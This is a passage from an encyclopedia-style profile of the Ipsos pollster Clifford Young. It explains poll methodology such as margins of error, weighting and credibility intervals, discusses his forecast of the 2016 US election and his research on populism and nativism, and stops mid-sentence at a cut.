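# Clifford Young: Ipsos pollster and scholar of public opinion

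## Training, Brazil and the rise to head of Ipsos's US public affairs business

Clifford Young is an American pollster and scholar of public opinion. He is chair of Ipsos Public Affairs and Strategic Insights, part of the French research company Ipsos, and a visiting professor of political science at Texas A&M University. He started the company's public affairs business in Brazil and later led the one in the United States for almost ten years. Ipsos polls people in many countries about artificial intelligence, and Young writes some of the commentary on the results. In Ipsos's *What Americans agree on about AI*, for example, he and the data journalist Bernard Mendez report that both Republicans and Democrats want the government to regulate AI.

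### Ipsos and how its polls work

Ipsos began in France in 1975 as a market research company, and its shares have traded in Paris since 1999. It studies brands, advertising, customers and citizens. Ipsos (2024) reported more than 20,000 employees in 90 markets and about 5,000 clients. The Ipsos Public Affairs division polls citizens for clients including governments, news organisations and businesses.

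A national poll uses a sample, a small group of people whose answers stand for everyone's. If pollsters choose people at random, with a known probability of selection for every adult, the sample will tend to resemble the population in age, income and opinion, give or take an error whose likely size a statistician can calculate. That error depends on the number of interviews and hardly at all on the size of the country.

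Between 6 and 9 November 2026, just after the US midterm elections, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,705 adults for the news agency Reuters and found that 32% approved of Donald Trump's handling of the presidency. Because Ipsos interviewed only a sample, this figure had a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, meaning it was likely to be within 2.4 points of the true one. For a simple random sample, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of interviews, which gives 2.4 points for 1,705 interviews. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that over many such polls, about 19 in 20 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews, because n is under a square root. Groups within a poll have larger margins because they contain fewer people. The margin for the 477 Republicans in the Reuters sample was 4.6 points,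 about twice the margin for the whole sample.

The people who answer a poll never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight the results, counting some answers more heavily than others. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, each of their answers counts double. In the Reuters poll, 1,352 of the 1,705 people interviewed, or 79%, said they were registered to vote at their current address. The published figure is 76% because respondents who were less likely to be registered counted for more. Weighting also makes results somewhat less precise, which probably explains why the margin of error for Republicans was slightly above the 4.5 points that the formula gives.

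Ipsos drew the respondents from KnowledgePanel, a pool of people in the United States who have agreed to answer online surveys regularly. Many online panels consist of volunteers who signed up through a website, so nobody knows how likely any particular adult was to be included. Ipsos recruits KnowledgePanel by writing to a random selection of home addresses, and it provides a device and internet access to households that have neither. This random selection provides the basis for a margin of error, although people can still decline the invitation.

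When a news organisation commissions a poll, it usually settles the topics and wording with the pollster, who then selects the sample, runs the interviews and weights the results. The journalists write the stories, and the poll carries both names. Ipsos also publishes a "topline", which lists each question as respondents saw it with the percentages for every answer, so anyone who doubts a headline can check it. Media polls are the most public part of a pollster's work, but they reveal little of the rest. In *The Three-Hatted Pollster*, the opening chapter of their book on how to use polls, Young and his Ipsos colleague Kathryn Ziemer (2024) mention thousands of projects unrelated to elections whose results belong to the clients who paid for them.

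### Training and a first client

Young earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and his master's and doctorate at the University of Chicago. He also trained in survey sampling at the University of Michigan and in political psychology at Stanford. According to The Org's *Clifford Young*, an entry in an online directory of companies and their staff, his doctorate was in sociology, with a focus on statistics and public opinion. The entry is careless in places, listing him as "Senior Vice President" of a school at Johns Hopkins University where he was an adjunct professor. Sociology is still plausible, and it fits Young's description of his younger self as a quantitative social scientist.

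In the chapter with Ziemer, Young describes how his first paying client made him see what that training had left out. He had just finished his doctorate and, by his own account, thought he could do no wrong. The client was a group backing a candidate for the presidency of the Jockey Clube Brasileiro, a social club with a racecourse in Rio de Janeiro. The members had money and cared a great deal about the result, though Young admits that a poll for a club election sounds eccentric.

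As Chicago had taught him, Young designed a sample that would represent the club's members, wrote questions that did not push people towards an answer, and planned how to tell a simple story with the results. The fieldwork went well. When he presented the results by telephone, the client asked, "So, will I win? What do I need to do to win?" Young knew what share of the members supported the candidate, but he had no way to turn that share into a chance of victory and no advice on how to improve it.

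The client came back the next day with a poll that the other side had commissioned. It contradicted Young's, and the client wanted to know which was right. Young was speechless again, partly because his Portuguese was still halting, but more because he had no rules of thumb from past polls and elections for judging either poll. He writes that such rules existed but took him years to learn.

Young is the only source for this story, and he tells it in a book meant to supply the knowledge he lacked, so it has surely gained some polish. Still, it explains the direction his work took. The client wanted a forecast, a strategy and a verdict on two conflicting polls. All three required a well-drawn sample of club members, but the sample alone was not enough for any of them. Young and Ziemer later built their book around the same three tasks of predicting, persuading and assessing.

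### Brazil and the move to North America

Young first based his career in Brazil, where he started the Ipsos Public Affairs practice, ran it as managing director, and taught at the University of São Paulo. Polling methods that work in one country may fail in another. A pollster in the United States can start from a nearly complete list of postal addresses. Where no such list exists, pollsters depend more on the sample design, the rules that decide whom interviewers approach. A common solution is to select districts at random, then dwellings within each district, then one person in each dwelling. Bad roads, violence or fear of the authorities can disrupt any of these steps.

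This kind of work became one of Young's specialities. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' speaker biography, *Clifford Young*, describes him as an expert on polling in emerging markets and in "adverse and hostile conditions", and credits him with leading Ipsos's global practice in election polling and political risk. The experience set him apart from American pollsters who had worked only in the United States, and Ipsos emphasised it when it promoted him.

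By 2012 he was working in North America. Darrell Bricker, global chief executive of Ipsos Public Affairs, later said that Young had played a big part in the company's successful polling of that year's US elections. In May 2014 Ipsos made him president of Ipsos Public Affairs in the United States, running the division's business operations there. He continued to lead the company's election work worldwide. In the same reshuffle, John Vidmar, a methods specialist, became the division's chairman and took on a review of its sampling across the region. Julia Clark took over the daily running of the Chicago team and reported to Young.

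According to Bricker, Young had polled more than 80 elections; the figure in the Chicago Council's biography is more than 100. Both figures come from texts written to recommend him. They are evidence of wide experience, but not of how often the polls were right.

### Media partners and a public role

When Ipsos announced the promotion, Reuters was the only media partner it named. By April 2023, according to Ipsos (2023), Young oversaw partnerships with ABC News, Axios, NPR, Thomson Reuters, USA Today and The Washington Post. According to The Org's entry, he also integrated two large acquisitions, built up the division's data science and made the Ipsos brand better known through polling and "earned media", meaning coverage that a company does not pay for. A poll for ABC News or Reuters therefore gave the news organisation a story and put the Ipsos name in front of governments and companies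 that might buy research of their own.

Young did much of this public work himself. Ipsos' *Political Perspectives*, a running list of interviews with the company's staff, lists him on the political radio channel POTUS every second Wednesday through the summer of 2020, explaining what Americans thought about masks, school reopenings and voting by mail. On the night of the 2022 midterms he discussed the results on the BBC's *Americast*. Most of the other entries concern presidential approval, inflation and the next election. In July 2021 he and the political scientist Justin Gest also published an opinion article in *Time* on what it would take for the United States to reach herd immunity against COVID-19.

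In April 2023 the Ad Council, an American non-profit that produces public service advertising, elected Young to its board of directors. He had served on its research committee for nine years, so he joined it at about the time he became head of the US business.

### Later titles and the present post

Biographies of Young give different job titles, mostly because organisations leave old biographies online. Ipsos's list of interviews still had him as president of US Public Affairs on 28 November 2023, but as president of polling and societal trends in the entry for 30 November. Ipsos began to use the new title in public that week, though it may have appointed him somewhat earlier.

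Others took over the wider US division. Michael Link ran it on an interim basis for about six months in 2024, and on 22 November Ipsos appointed Julia Glidden, a former Microsoft and IBM executive, as group president. Young stayed on as president of polling and societal trends. He still held that title on 3 July 2025, when Texas A&M University published *Renowned Pollster Clifford Young Joins Bush School As Visiting Political Science Professor*. Six days later Ipsos (2025) announced that Alec Tyson had joined as lead pollster and head of its US polling practice.

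Young seems to have become chair in the same period. *Clifford Young*, a biography on the site of The Conference Board, an American business research group, lists him as chair and describes his book *Nativist Nation*, due in September 2025, as forthcoming. That suggests a date of summer 2025, although someone may have updated the job title without changing the rest of the text. The Org's entry mixes old and new titles in this way, with "Chair" in the heading and "President" in the first sentence.

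Young is now chair of Ipsos Public Affairs and Strategic Insights, the title Ipsos prints beneath his article on AI. The Chicago Council's biography and a 2026 byline still give his old title, president of Ipsos US Public Affairs, which Ipsos had stopped using for him by the end of 2023.

The change of title matters to readers of the company's recent polls because Tyson now heads the team that conducts them in the United States. He is also the contact for the Reuters survey of November 2026. Young still publishes interpretation under his own name. Ipsos's *Level-setting the midterms heading into Labor Day* (2026), which he co-wrote, appeared on 28 August and used five charts to argue that the cost of living would define the November elections. In his articles on AI, he and his co-authors likewise present a handful of charts from Ipsos's data and briefly interpret each one.

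### Teaching

Young has taught for much of his career while working at Ipsos. After São Paulo he taught in the United States, and in 2023 he held posts at two schools of international affairs, as an instructor at Columbia University and an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins. His courses covered public opinion and political risk. He has also taught forecasting and decision science, the study of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain.

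Texas A&M's Bush School of Government and Public Service appointed him visiting professor for the 2025–26 academic year to teach political behaviour, public opinion and forecasting. The school had long employed practitioners alongside conventional academics, but its political science department had not, and department head Guy Whitten described Young as its first. According to his Texas A&M faculty page, *Clifford Young*, his research there concerns decision-making under uncertainty and the measurement of populism and grievance. He also writes a newsletter, *Polling and Patterns*, with speculative essays on politics and science fiction. His courses draw on the book he wrote with Ziemer and start with a problem he failed to solve in Rio, how to tell whether a poll is right and what it implies about who will win.

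## How Young judges polls and forecasts elections

Young's best-documented forecast concerns the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won although nearly every pollster expected Hillary Clinton to. Five months before the vote, Young and a colleague rated the race almost even, but on the eve of the election Ipsos gave Clinton a 90% chance of winning. Young and Ziemer return to that election repeatedly in their book on how to judge polls and forecast from them.

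### The 2016 forecast

Young and Julia Clark published their forecast for the US presidential election on 2 June 2016 and reissued it after the election with comments on what they had got wrong. Young and Clark (2017), in *Is Trump a 'Spoiler' or a 'Game-Changer'?*, started from a base-rate model, which forecasts from how often similar past elections had a given result and ignores current voting-intention polls. Their model considered only whether the sitting leader was running and how many people approved of the government. President Barack Obama could not run again, so Clinton counted as a "successor" from the same party, and the model gave her a 28% chance. On average, base-rate models gave the party out of power, the Republicans, 70% or more. When Young and Clark converted the polls into a probability, however, Clinton's chance was 84%.

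Their forecast was a weighted average of the two. They gave the base-rate model a weight of 55% and the polls 45%:

0.55 × 28% + 0.45 × 84% = 15.4% + 37.8% ≈ 53%

They gave the base-rate model slightly more weight because, in their experience, such models outperform polls. They normally moved weight towards the polls as an election approached, since polls taken many months ahead predict poorly.

Young and Clark also doubted that 2016 was a normal election. In their database of more than 500 elections, about 85% were choices between "more of the same" and "throw the bums out". The other 15% were "disruptive" elections, in which an agitated public made past behaviour a poor guide. In their view, forecasters should trust the polls if Trump was a "spoiler" who split the party and lost, and the base-rate model if he was a "game-changer" who won. This was little help, because a forecaster would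 have to know whether Trump was going to win before deciding how to weight the polls and the model.

By 7 November, Ipsos's *FINAL Pre-Election Core Political Daily* (2016) gave Clinton a 90% chance of winning, citing her five-point national lead and Ipsos's state polls. The Jerusalem Post reported that the state polls had her on course for 303 electoral votes, with 270 needed to win. She won the national popular vote by 2.1 points but lost the Electoral College.

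Ipsos first attributed the miss to turnout. The day after the vote, its *Statement on Polling for the US Presidential Election* (2016), which listed Young as a contact, said that early counts suggested a turnout of 52%, while its last poll had assumed 60%. Votes were still being counted at the time. Young and Clark's 2017 comments do not mention turnout and call the miss an error of interpretation rather than data. They argue that pollsters and commentators had treated the race as Clinton's to win or lose and so failed to see how close it was.

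That is only half convincing, because Young and Clark also concede that the polls overstated Clinton in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Ipsos's last Wisconsin poll, in a list compiled by the political scientist Drew Linzer, had Clinton ahead of Trump by 46% to 40%. Trump won the state by 47.2% to 46.5%, according to Literary Hub's *How Pollsters Got the 2016 Election So Wrong*. Better interpretation could have made Ipsos less confident, but it could not have corrected an error of almost seven points in the margin, which was in the data. The New York Times later reported three likely causes of the errors across the industry: undecided voters chose Trump late, his supporters turned out in greater numbers than expected, and many state polls did not adjust for education.

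### Three roles for a pollster

In *Polls, Pollsters, and Public Opinion*, Young and Ziemer divide the pollster's work into three roles. The "data scientist" assesses whether a poll is accurate, mostly for the media but also for all other clients. The "fortune teller" predicts what will happen, often for companies and investors. The "spin doctor" finds the message most likely to persuade, for politicians, governments and businesses. In one chapter, they work out the best message for each of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Lula and Bolsonaro.

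A pollster may play one role or all three, but Young and Ziemer (2024) insist in *The Pollster in Society* that every pollster must at least be a data scientist or risk losing credibility. The roles can conflict. A client who pays for a winning message wants to change people's minds, while a newspaper wants to know what people already think. Readers therefore need to know which role the pollster was playing.

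### How polls go wrong

Young and Ziemer assess polls using a simplified form of total survey error, a framework that covers sampling error and four other sources of error.

The margin of error measures only sampling error. Coverage bias arises when some people have no chance of taking part, for instance because they have no telephone or internet access. Young and Ziemer blame coverage bias for the error in polls before Argentina's 2019 primary, when online and telephone surveys reached too few poorer voters and underestimated Alberto Fernández's lead over President Mauricio Macri.

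Nonresponse bias arises when the people who decline to answer differ from those who agree. Weighting can correct for this if age, education or another trait the pollster knows accounts for the difference. It fails if, among people of the same age and education, one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer. *Modern Polling* argues that if Trump's supporters avoid polls, demographic weighting will not restore the missing support.

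Measurement error comes from the questionnaire, including its wording, question order and answer choices. Estimation error comes from the adjustments that turn raw answers into a result. The hardest adjustment in an election poll is deciding who will vote. In a common method developed by the polling company Gallup, pollsters score respondents on several questions about voting and rank them. If they expect 60% turnout, they count the top 60% as likely voters and exclude the rest. Pollsters can therefore interview the right people, record their answers correctly and still get the result wrong. Young and Ziemer find that coverage bias and estimation error account for most polling misses.

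They picture total error as the longest side of a right-angled triangle, with sampling and non-sampling error as the two shorter sides. If sampling error is 3 points and non-sampling error is 4, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Four times as many interviews would halve the sampling error to 1.5 points, but the total would fall only to about 4.3. According to research that *Predicting elections* cites, the real error of polls is about twice the sampling error that pollsters estimate.

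Averaging many polls has the same limit, because it cannot remove an error that the polls share. The simplest average counts every poll equally. A more refined one weights each poll by its precision, which depends mostly on its size. If 1,000 people in one poll give a candidate 48% and 3,000 in another give 52%, the combined figure is about 51%. Ten national polls from the last days of the 2016 campaign together had 17,677 interviews and a margin of error of 0.7 points. They put Clinton ahead by 3.2 points on average, close to her actual lead of 2.1. But all six late polls in Linzer's list for Wisconsin, which she lost, had her ahead. Even when he treated each poll as if it had one-twentieth of its interviews, her estimated chance of winning the state was 85.7%.

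### Why Ipsos published 3.6 instead of 2.9

In January 2026 Ipsos interviewed 1,120 adults online about media and advertising. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,120), or about 2.9 points, for a 50% answer. Ipsos's *Future of Attention Survey* (2026) gave 3.6 points and called it a "credibility interval".

The respondents came from Ipsos's own online panel, from partner panels and from "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse the web. Unlike KnowledgePanel, this is not a random sample, so it has no true margin of error. Ipsos's 2012 paper *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling* describes a substitute based on Bayesian statistics, which use data to update a starting belief about the answer. The published formula starts by treating every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. After 1,120 answers split evenly, the updated belief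 has a 95% range of plus or minus 2.9 points, the same figure as above.

The rest of the gap comes from weighting, which reduces precision. Statisticians express this loss as a "design effect". Ipsos gave a design effect of 1.5 for this survey, so its 1,120 interviews are about as precise as 747 would be without weighting. The interval grows by the square root of 1.5, from 2.9 points to about 3.6. The 2012 paper used 1.3, which would have given 3.3. Ipsos's *Core Political Data* (2022) reported 3.8 points for 1,003 people, which also fits a design effect of 1.5.

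This part of the calculation applies to offline polls as well as online ones. *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, explains that design effects can substantially enlarge any poll's margin of error. The 2026 release also gives a second interval, of 5.1 points, "adjusted" for the design effect, but doesn't show how Ipsos calculated it. It equals 3.6 plus 1.5. That may be a coincidence, but adding a design effect to an interval would be a mistake, and the 3.6 already seems to include the design effect.

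The assumption behind the interval matters more than its size. Ipsos has to assume that, after adjusting for known differences, people's willingness to take online surveys is unrelated to the opinions it measures. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) warned that the interval fails if the model behind it fails, and that the model is hard to check. It added that random-sample polls also rely on assumptions, because so many people refuse to take part. Ipsos's *Our Brave New World*, a reply that named Young as a contact, called the warning fair. The company agreed that online samples suffer from self-selection, nonresponse and gaps in coverage, and said that blending several sources would reduce the bias of any one of them. Blending does help if the sources have different faults, but much less if they all attract people who like answering surveys.

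### Two diagnoses

Young and Ziemer apply their framework to two cases. In July 2016, the Reuters/Ipsos tracker, a poll repeated throughout the campaign, gave different results from the other polls. In *Assessing a Single Poll during the 2016 US Presidential Election*, Young and Ziemer (2024) examine each type of error in turn. They check whether the polls' ranges for Clinton's lead overlap, since two polls may differ by chance alone. They then consider how Ipsos reached and weighted its respondents, who was likely to vote, and how the questionnaire worked.

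The margin of error for a lead is wider than the margin for one candidate's share, because a person who switches candidates changes the lead by two votes. In Ipsos's last Wisconsin poll, of 842 people, the margin for each candidate's share was at most 3.4 points. The margin for Clinton's six-point lead was about 6.3 points, even before allowing for weighting.

Most of the July diagnosis deals with measurement, particularly answers such as "don't know", "neither" and "other". These options can shift a lead. If people who lean towards one candidate are more likely to choose "neither", that candidate loses support in the poll but may regain it on election day.

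The second case is the Greek referendum of July 2015, in which voters rejected the terms of an international bailout by 61.3% to 38.7%. Young and Ziemer (2024), in *The Case of Grexit and Assessing the Polls in Aggregate*, average 31 polls and find "no" ahead by 5.6 points, compared with an actual margin of 22.6. Number Cruncher's *Why are the polls getting it wrong in so many countries?* instead shows "yes" ahead by 0.3 points in the final polls.

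Young and Ziemer proceed by elimination:

- **Sampling:** the polls contained more than 31,000 interviews, so chance could explain an error of only about one point.
- **Measurement:** the ballot question was obscure and placed "no" before "yes", but Young and Ziemer do not consider this the main cause.
- **Coverage:** about 90% of Greeks had a telephone. The least educated, whom telephone polls tend to miss, leaned slightly towards "yes", so missing them should have made "no" look stronger.
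- **Nonresponse:** they set it aside for simplicity, on the assumption that weighting had corrected it.
- **Estimation:** this was the remaining suspect, and they tested it with an Ipsos tracking poll.

The tracking poll interviewed 800 people a day and combined three days of interviews at a time. Among all adults, "no" led by about 7 points. When Young and Ziemer kept only the 65% most likely to vote, close to the actual turnout of 63%, the lead rose to 24 points. They conclude that the pollsters had counted too many people who would stay at home.

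The fit is striking, but it comes from one company's data and a cut-off chosen when the turnout was already known. Ignoring nonresponse also excludes the main rival explanation. HuffPost suggested that "no" voters may have become less willing to answer pollsters after Greece defaulted on its debt, and noted that young and poor people, who were likely to vote "no", respond less anyway. Both explanations could be partly true. Young and Ziemer admit that ignoring nonresponse is a significant assumption, and in their list of polling misses they attribute errors in the 2020 US election to it.

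### Is there a stable opinion to measure?

All this effort makes sense only if people have opinions that last longer than the interview. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people do not. When researchers asked the same people the same policy questions years apart, many changed their answers, seemingly at random. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes" because they came from people who had no real opinion and picked a reply only because an interviewer had asked for one.

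In *When Public Opinion Is Stable and When It Is Not*, Young and Ziemer (2024) set out both sides of the question and argue firmly that public opinion is stable in the aggregate. They argue that random answers largely cancel out in a large group. Suppose 400 people in a sample of 1,000 have settled views, 300 in favour of a policy and 100 against, and the other 600 answer as if tossing a coin. Each poll will show about 600 people in favour, or 60%, even if hundreds of people change their answers each time.

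The example also shows the reply's limits. The 60% is stable, but most of the sample has no view, and the true figure among people who do is 75%. A steady percentage is good evidence that the next poll will find something similar, but much weaker evidence that most people mean what they said. Random answers also cancel out only if they are truly random. If question wording or order nudges people without opinions towards the same answer, the error remains in the total.

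Druckman and Leeper similarly argue that whether opinion is stable depends largely on whether one studies the public as a whole or the individuals in it. Freeder, Lenz and Turney write in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that scholars agree individual answers are unstable but dispute whether people change their minds or surveys measure their views badly. Young and Ziemer accept that opinion is less stable under some conditions, and discuss how little people know, how much an issue matters to them and how a pollster words the question. Their claim is strongest for votes and approval ratings, on which most people have a view, and weakest for unfamiliar policies.

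### Rules for forecasting

Young's forecasts rely heavily on approval ratings. Projects21's *Predicting 2016* (2015) gave the odds below, which come from Ipsos's analysis of more than 450 elections worldwide since 1938.

| Approval of the sitting leader | Chance of winning if the leader runs | Chance for a successor from the same party |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 6% |
| 45% | 78% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 28% |
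| 55% | 96% | 49% |
| 60% | 98% | 71% |

A sitting leader with 50% approval is thus about three times as likely to win as a successor. A successor has better than even odds only if the outgoing leader's approval is above 55%. The table is also sensitive to small changes. Obama's average approval of 45% in October 2015 implied a 14% chance for Clinton, while the 28% chance that Young and Clark used in June 2016 corresponds to 50% approval, so a five-point rise doubled her chances. The model is also less secure than the number of elections suggests, because only 19 of those held between 1938 and 2015 were for the US presidency. The rest are useful only if voters in other countries reward and punish governments in much the same way as American voters.

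Another rule uses polls that ask which issue is most important and which candidate would handle it best. According to Ipsos's *What do Americans feel is the most important issue facing the country?*, the candidate who leads on that issue wins about 85% of the time.

Young uses the term "triangulation" for combining several kinds of evidence to make a forecast. At a conference after the 2020 election, he said that a model built on more than 800 elections had shown a narrow win for Joe Biden, with Republicans keeping the Senate, to be more likely than large Democratic gains. ARF's *There Were Always Mixed Signals* summarises the talk. Biden won, but Democrats gained control of the Senate after two runoffs in Georgia.

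In January 2024 Ipsos (2024) described three separate models, one based on polls, one on the main issue, and one on approval and incumbency, and called the coming election highly uncertain. Three months later, in *Fortune*, Young and Jackson (2024) argued that most pollsters had left "saving democracy" off their lists of issues, that it would beat the economy and immigration as the main issue of the election, and that Biden was "down, but not out". Biden withdrew in July and Trump won in November. Ipsos later reported that the economy tended to be the top issue through 2024, with threats to democracy behind it. Young had apparently applied the 85% rule to the wrong issue, so the rule itself had not necessarily failed. It can produce a forecast only after someone decides which issues to list and how to group them.

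### Would triangulation have helped in 2016?

It would have made Ipsos more cautious. The forecast depends heavily on the weights, as a few alternatives show. The 55% row comes from Young and Clark, and the others are illustrative.

| Weight on the base-rate model (28%) | Weight on the polls (84%) | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 39% |
| 55% | 45% | 53% |
| 20% | 80% | 73% |
| 0% | 100% | 84% |

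Trump becomes the favourite once the base-rate model has more than about 61% of the weight. That model can have had very little weight in the final forecast, which gave Clinton a 90% chance of winning. Even if her chance based on the polls alone had been 100%, a base rate of 28% could have had a weight of at most 14%. If Ipsos had kept the June weights and base rate, and had used 90% as the poll-based estimate, it would have published a chance of about 56%.

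The Brier score is one way to compare such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Because Clinton lost, the 90% forecast scores 0.81, the June forecast of 53% scores 0.28, and a coin toss scores 0.25. Triangulation would have spared Ipsos a bad miss, but it would have done no better than a coin toss. The base-rate model alone scores 0.08, but one election cannot show that it was the better model, especially since Clinton won the popular vote.

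Adding the main issue might not have helped either. The model in Graefe's *Issue-handling beats leadership*, based on which candidate voters trusted more on the issues, predicted a Clinton victory. Ipsos also could not have simply shifted its polls towards Trump. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) found that whether US polls favour Republicans or Democrats in a given election is close to random.

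In their 2017 comments, Young and Clark wrote that they should have listened to themselves more. But their stated method was to trust the polls more as the election approached, so following it partly caused the high number in November. They chose the weights from experience and gave no formula for changing them or for recognising a disruptive election in time. Young and Ziemer recommend sensitivity analysis, which means trying other assumptions to see how far the forecast moves. That would have exposed the problem in 2016, but it would not have shown which weights were right. To find that out, Ipsos would have to set the weights before each election and publish every resulting forecast, including the failures.

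## Populism and nativism in Young's research

When Young and Clark forecast the 2016 election, they could not say whether Trump would split the Republican Party or take it over. In his research on populism, Young tries to explain how a candidate like Trump can win. He combines a general model of populism with a more specific argument about American nativism, the idea that immigrants are not "real" Americans.

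### Populism as a strategy

*The Resurgence and Spread of Populism?* (2017), which Young published in the *SAIS Review of International Affairs*, defines populism as a political strategy for gaining power. The definition covers both left and right because it concerns how politicians seek power rather than what they would do with it. The paper draws on historical cases, earlier research and international surveys to argue that a populist episode needs a political entrepreneur, an opportunity structure and public appeal.

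Ipsos (2017) explained these terms in its account of a panel discussion that Young moderated. The political entrepreneur is a leader who gives discontent a voice. The opportunity structure consists of conditions that make people feel insecure, such as a recession, a war or fear of immigrants. Public appeal means that people favour going outside normal institutions to fix a system they consider broken.

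Ipsos's *Populism or a Banana?* cites the 2016 US election as a case in which all three conditions were present. Trump was the entrepreneur. In the summer of 2015 he was attacking immigrants in terms that would normally be expected to end a candidacy. For the opportunity structure, Young (2016) points to economic insecurity and rapid demographic change in *It's Nativism*. In 2014, 13.3% of the US population was foreign-born, the highest share in about a century. Public appeal was also strong. In Ipsos's 2016 survey, about 69% of Americans said the economy was rigged for the rich and powerful, and about the same share wanted a strong leader to take the country back from them.

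### The broken-system index

"Caudillo Syndrome" is Young's name, taken from the Spanish word for a strongman, for the outlook of people who believe that the system is rigged against them and that only a leader willing to break the rules can fix it. Ipsos first asked questions about this outlook in Latin America in 2005, and Young later adapted them for the United States.

Since 2016 Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether they agree with five such statements. Ipsos (2025) published the following results in the latest edition of its populism report.

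| Statement | 31-country average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The economy is "rigged to advantage the rich and powerful" | 68% | 66% |
| Traditional parties and politicians "don't care about people like me" | 64% | 65% |
| The country needs a strong leader to take it back "from the rich and powerful" | 64% | 68% |
| Experts "don't understand the lives of people like me" | 62% | 63% |
| To fix the country, "we need a strong leader willing to break the rules" | 47% | 38% |
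| **Broken-system index (average of the five)** | **61%** | **60%** |

The index is a simple average of agreement with its statements. A country would score 60% if six in ten people agreed with every statement and the rest with none, or if everyone agreed with three statements out of five. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of Americans think the system is broken. Asked directly in a separate question whether society is broken, 66% of Americans agreed, compared with 56% across all the countries.

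Ipsos interviewed 23,228 people in February and March 2025, including about 1,000 in the United States. Thailand had the highest index, at 77%, followed by Peru and South Africa. Switzerland had the lowest, at 42%. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because Ipsos's online samples in 12 of the countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and six of the seven highest scores come from those countries.

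The American index was 62% in 2016, rose to 65% in 2021 and has since stayed at about 60%. Although the average has been steady, views within the parties have changed. In Ipsos' *Is the system is still broken?*, Young and Mendez report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see a broken system before the 2024 election, and that Democrats were more likely to see one immediately afterwards. The index therefore partly measures whether a respondent's own side is in power.

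The Pew Research Center's findings on the United States are gloomier than Ipsos's. Pew found that 77% of Americans think their political system needs major changes or complete reform, which is unusually high for a rich country. On Ipsos's index, the United States scores lower than Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The two organisations ask about different things, and Ipsos's two questions about strong leaders may explain some of the difference.

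Young's role was to adapt the questions and interpret the answers. According to his Texas A&M biography, he "spearheaded" the tracker. The 2025 report lists another Ipsos employee, Jamie Stinson, as its contact, and Young's commentary on the results appeared separately.

### Elections and strongmen

Young also co-wrote the analysis behind Ipsos' *Populism Is Here to Stay, But Elections May Alleviate Political Frustration* (2023), which found that since 2016 the index had dropped slightly, on average, in countries that held a national election and risen in those that did not. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, noted especially steep falls between 2021 and 2022 in six countries where elections had changed the government. In Chile, Colombia, South Korea, Italy and Brazil the index fell by 14 or 15 points. It also fell by 6 points in Spain and South Africa, which held no national election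 in between, so elections cannot explain the whole drop. The falls did not always last, as Brazil's index rose from 57% in 2022 to 67% in 2023.

Young and Jackson (2024), in *The 'Caudillo Syndrome' is spreading around the world*, used the tracker to look ahead to that year's elections. They expected populist sentiment to weaken South Africa's ruling African National Congress, which later lost its parliamentary majority. They also wrote that the share of Britons who saw their country in decline had risen from 48% in 2021 to 78% in 2023, but the second figure seems to be a mistake, as Ipsos's 2025 report implies that it was 68%.

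Young and Jackson also argue that discontent can lead to very different governments. They count Emmanuel Macron in France as a politician who benefited from support for outsiders but worked within the system, and say that more extreme results require a leader willing to stoke the anger, such as Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil. That is plausible, but it makes the three-condition model hard to test, because a political entrepreneur is difficult to identify before he succeeds and the model sets no minimum for public appeal. In 2023 the Dutch index was only 48%, yet Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party came first in that year's parliamentary election. If 48% is enough, every country for which the 2025 report gives a 2023 score met the condition.

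### What if populism is a set of ideas?

Many political scientists define populism by its content. Svraka writes in *How populism and nativism matter for minorities* that scholars such as Cas Mudde see it as the belief that society is divided between a "pure people" and a "corrupt elite". Ipsos knew of the disagreement, and its *Understanding Society Beyond Populism* (2017) opened with an essay by Daniel Cameron and Young, followed by one by Mudde.

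If Mudde is right, voters can be populists even when no leader is exploiting their views, and wanting a strong leader is separate from populism. Two of the five statements in the index would then have to be dropped, changing some of the findings. South Korea's index is 71% and France's is 63%, but on the other three statements alone France averages 70% and South Korea 69%. France's trend would also change. Its index has fallen by 11 points since 2016, mostly because support for a rule-breaking leader fell from 80% to 42%. The share of French people who think the economy is rigged fell by only one point.

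Ipsos asks whether the main divide in society is between ordinary citizens and the elite, which is close to Mudde's definition of populism. In 2025, 68% agreed across the 31 countries and 64% in the United States. Ipsos reports this question separately and does not count it in the index.

In *It's Nativism*, Young defined populism as support for going outside institutions to fix a broken system. The index suits that definition, which describes an attitude, better than the strategic definition he published a year later. If populism is something politicians do, the index measures only how receptive voters are to it.

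In *When Populism Can Be Good*, Culpepper and Lee (2026) identify two kinds of populist opinion in their surveys in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. People who mainly complain of political failure tend to view minorities negatively, while those who mainly complain of economic unfairness tend to view them positively. This is a problem for the broken-system index under either definition, because the index averages both complaints. Two countries with the same score could be receptive to opposite kinds of politician.

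Ipsos's own data from Europe show a similar pattern. In France, 85% of radical-left supporters and 82% of radical-right supporters saw the main divide as one between citizens and the elite. When Ipsos asked whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, 25% of the radical left and 77% of the radical right agreed. In Sweden the figures were 15% and 84%.

### Nativism and the 2016 primaries

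That divide over immigration is central to *Nativist Nation* (Young and Goidel, 2025). Young and Goidel argue that nativism is the leading ideological feature of American politics and that economic, demographic and cultural conditions sometimes bring it to the surface. Their main example is the 2015–2016 Republican primaries, where they argue Trump's rhetoric reached voters who already held nativist views. The book uses original survey data. Young published an early version of the argument during the 2016 campaign.

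For that study Ipsos ran five polls between December 2015 and April 2016. Young measured nativism by asking people whether they agreed that:

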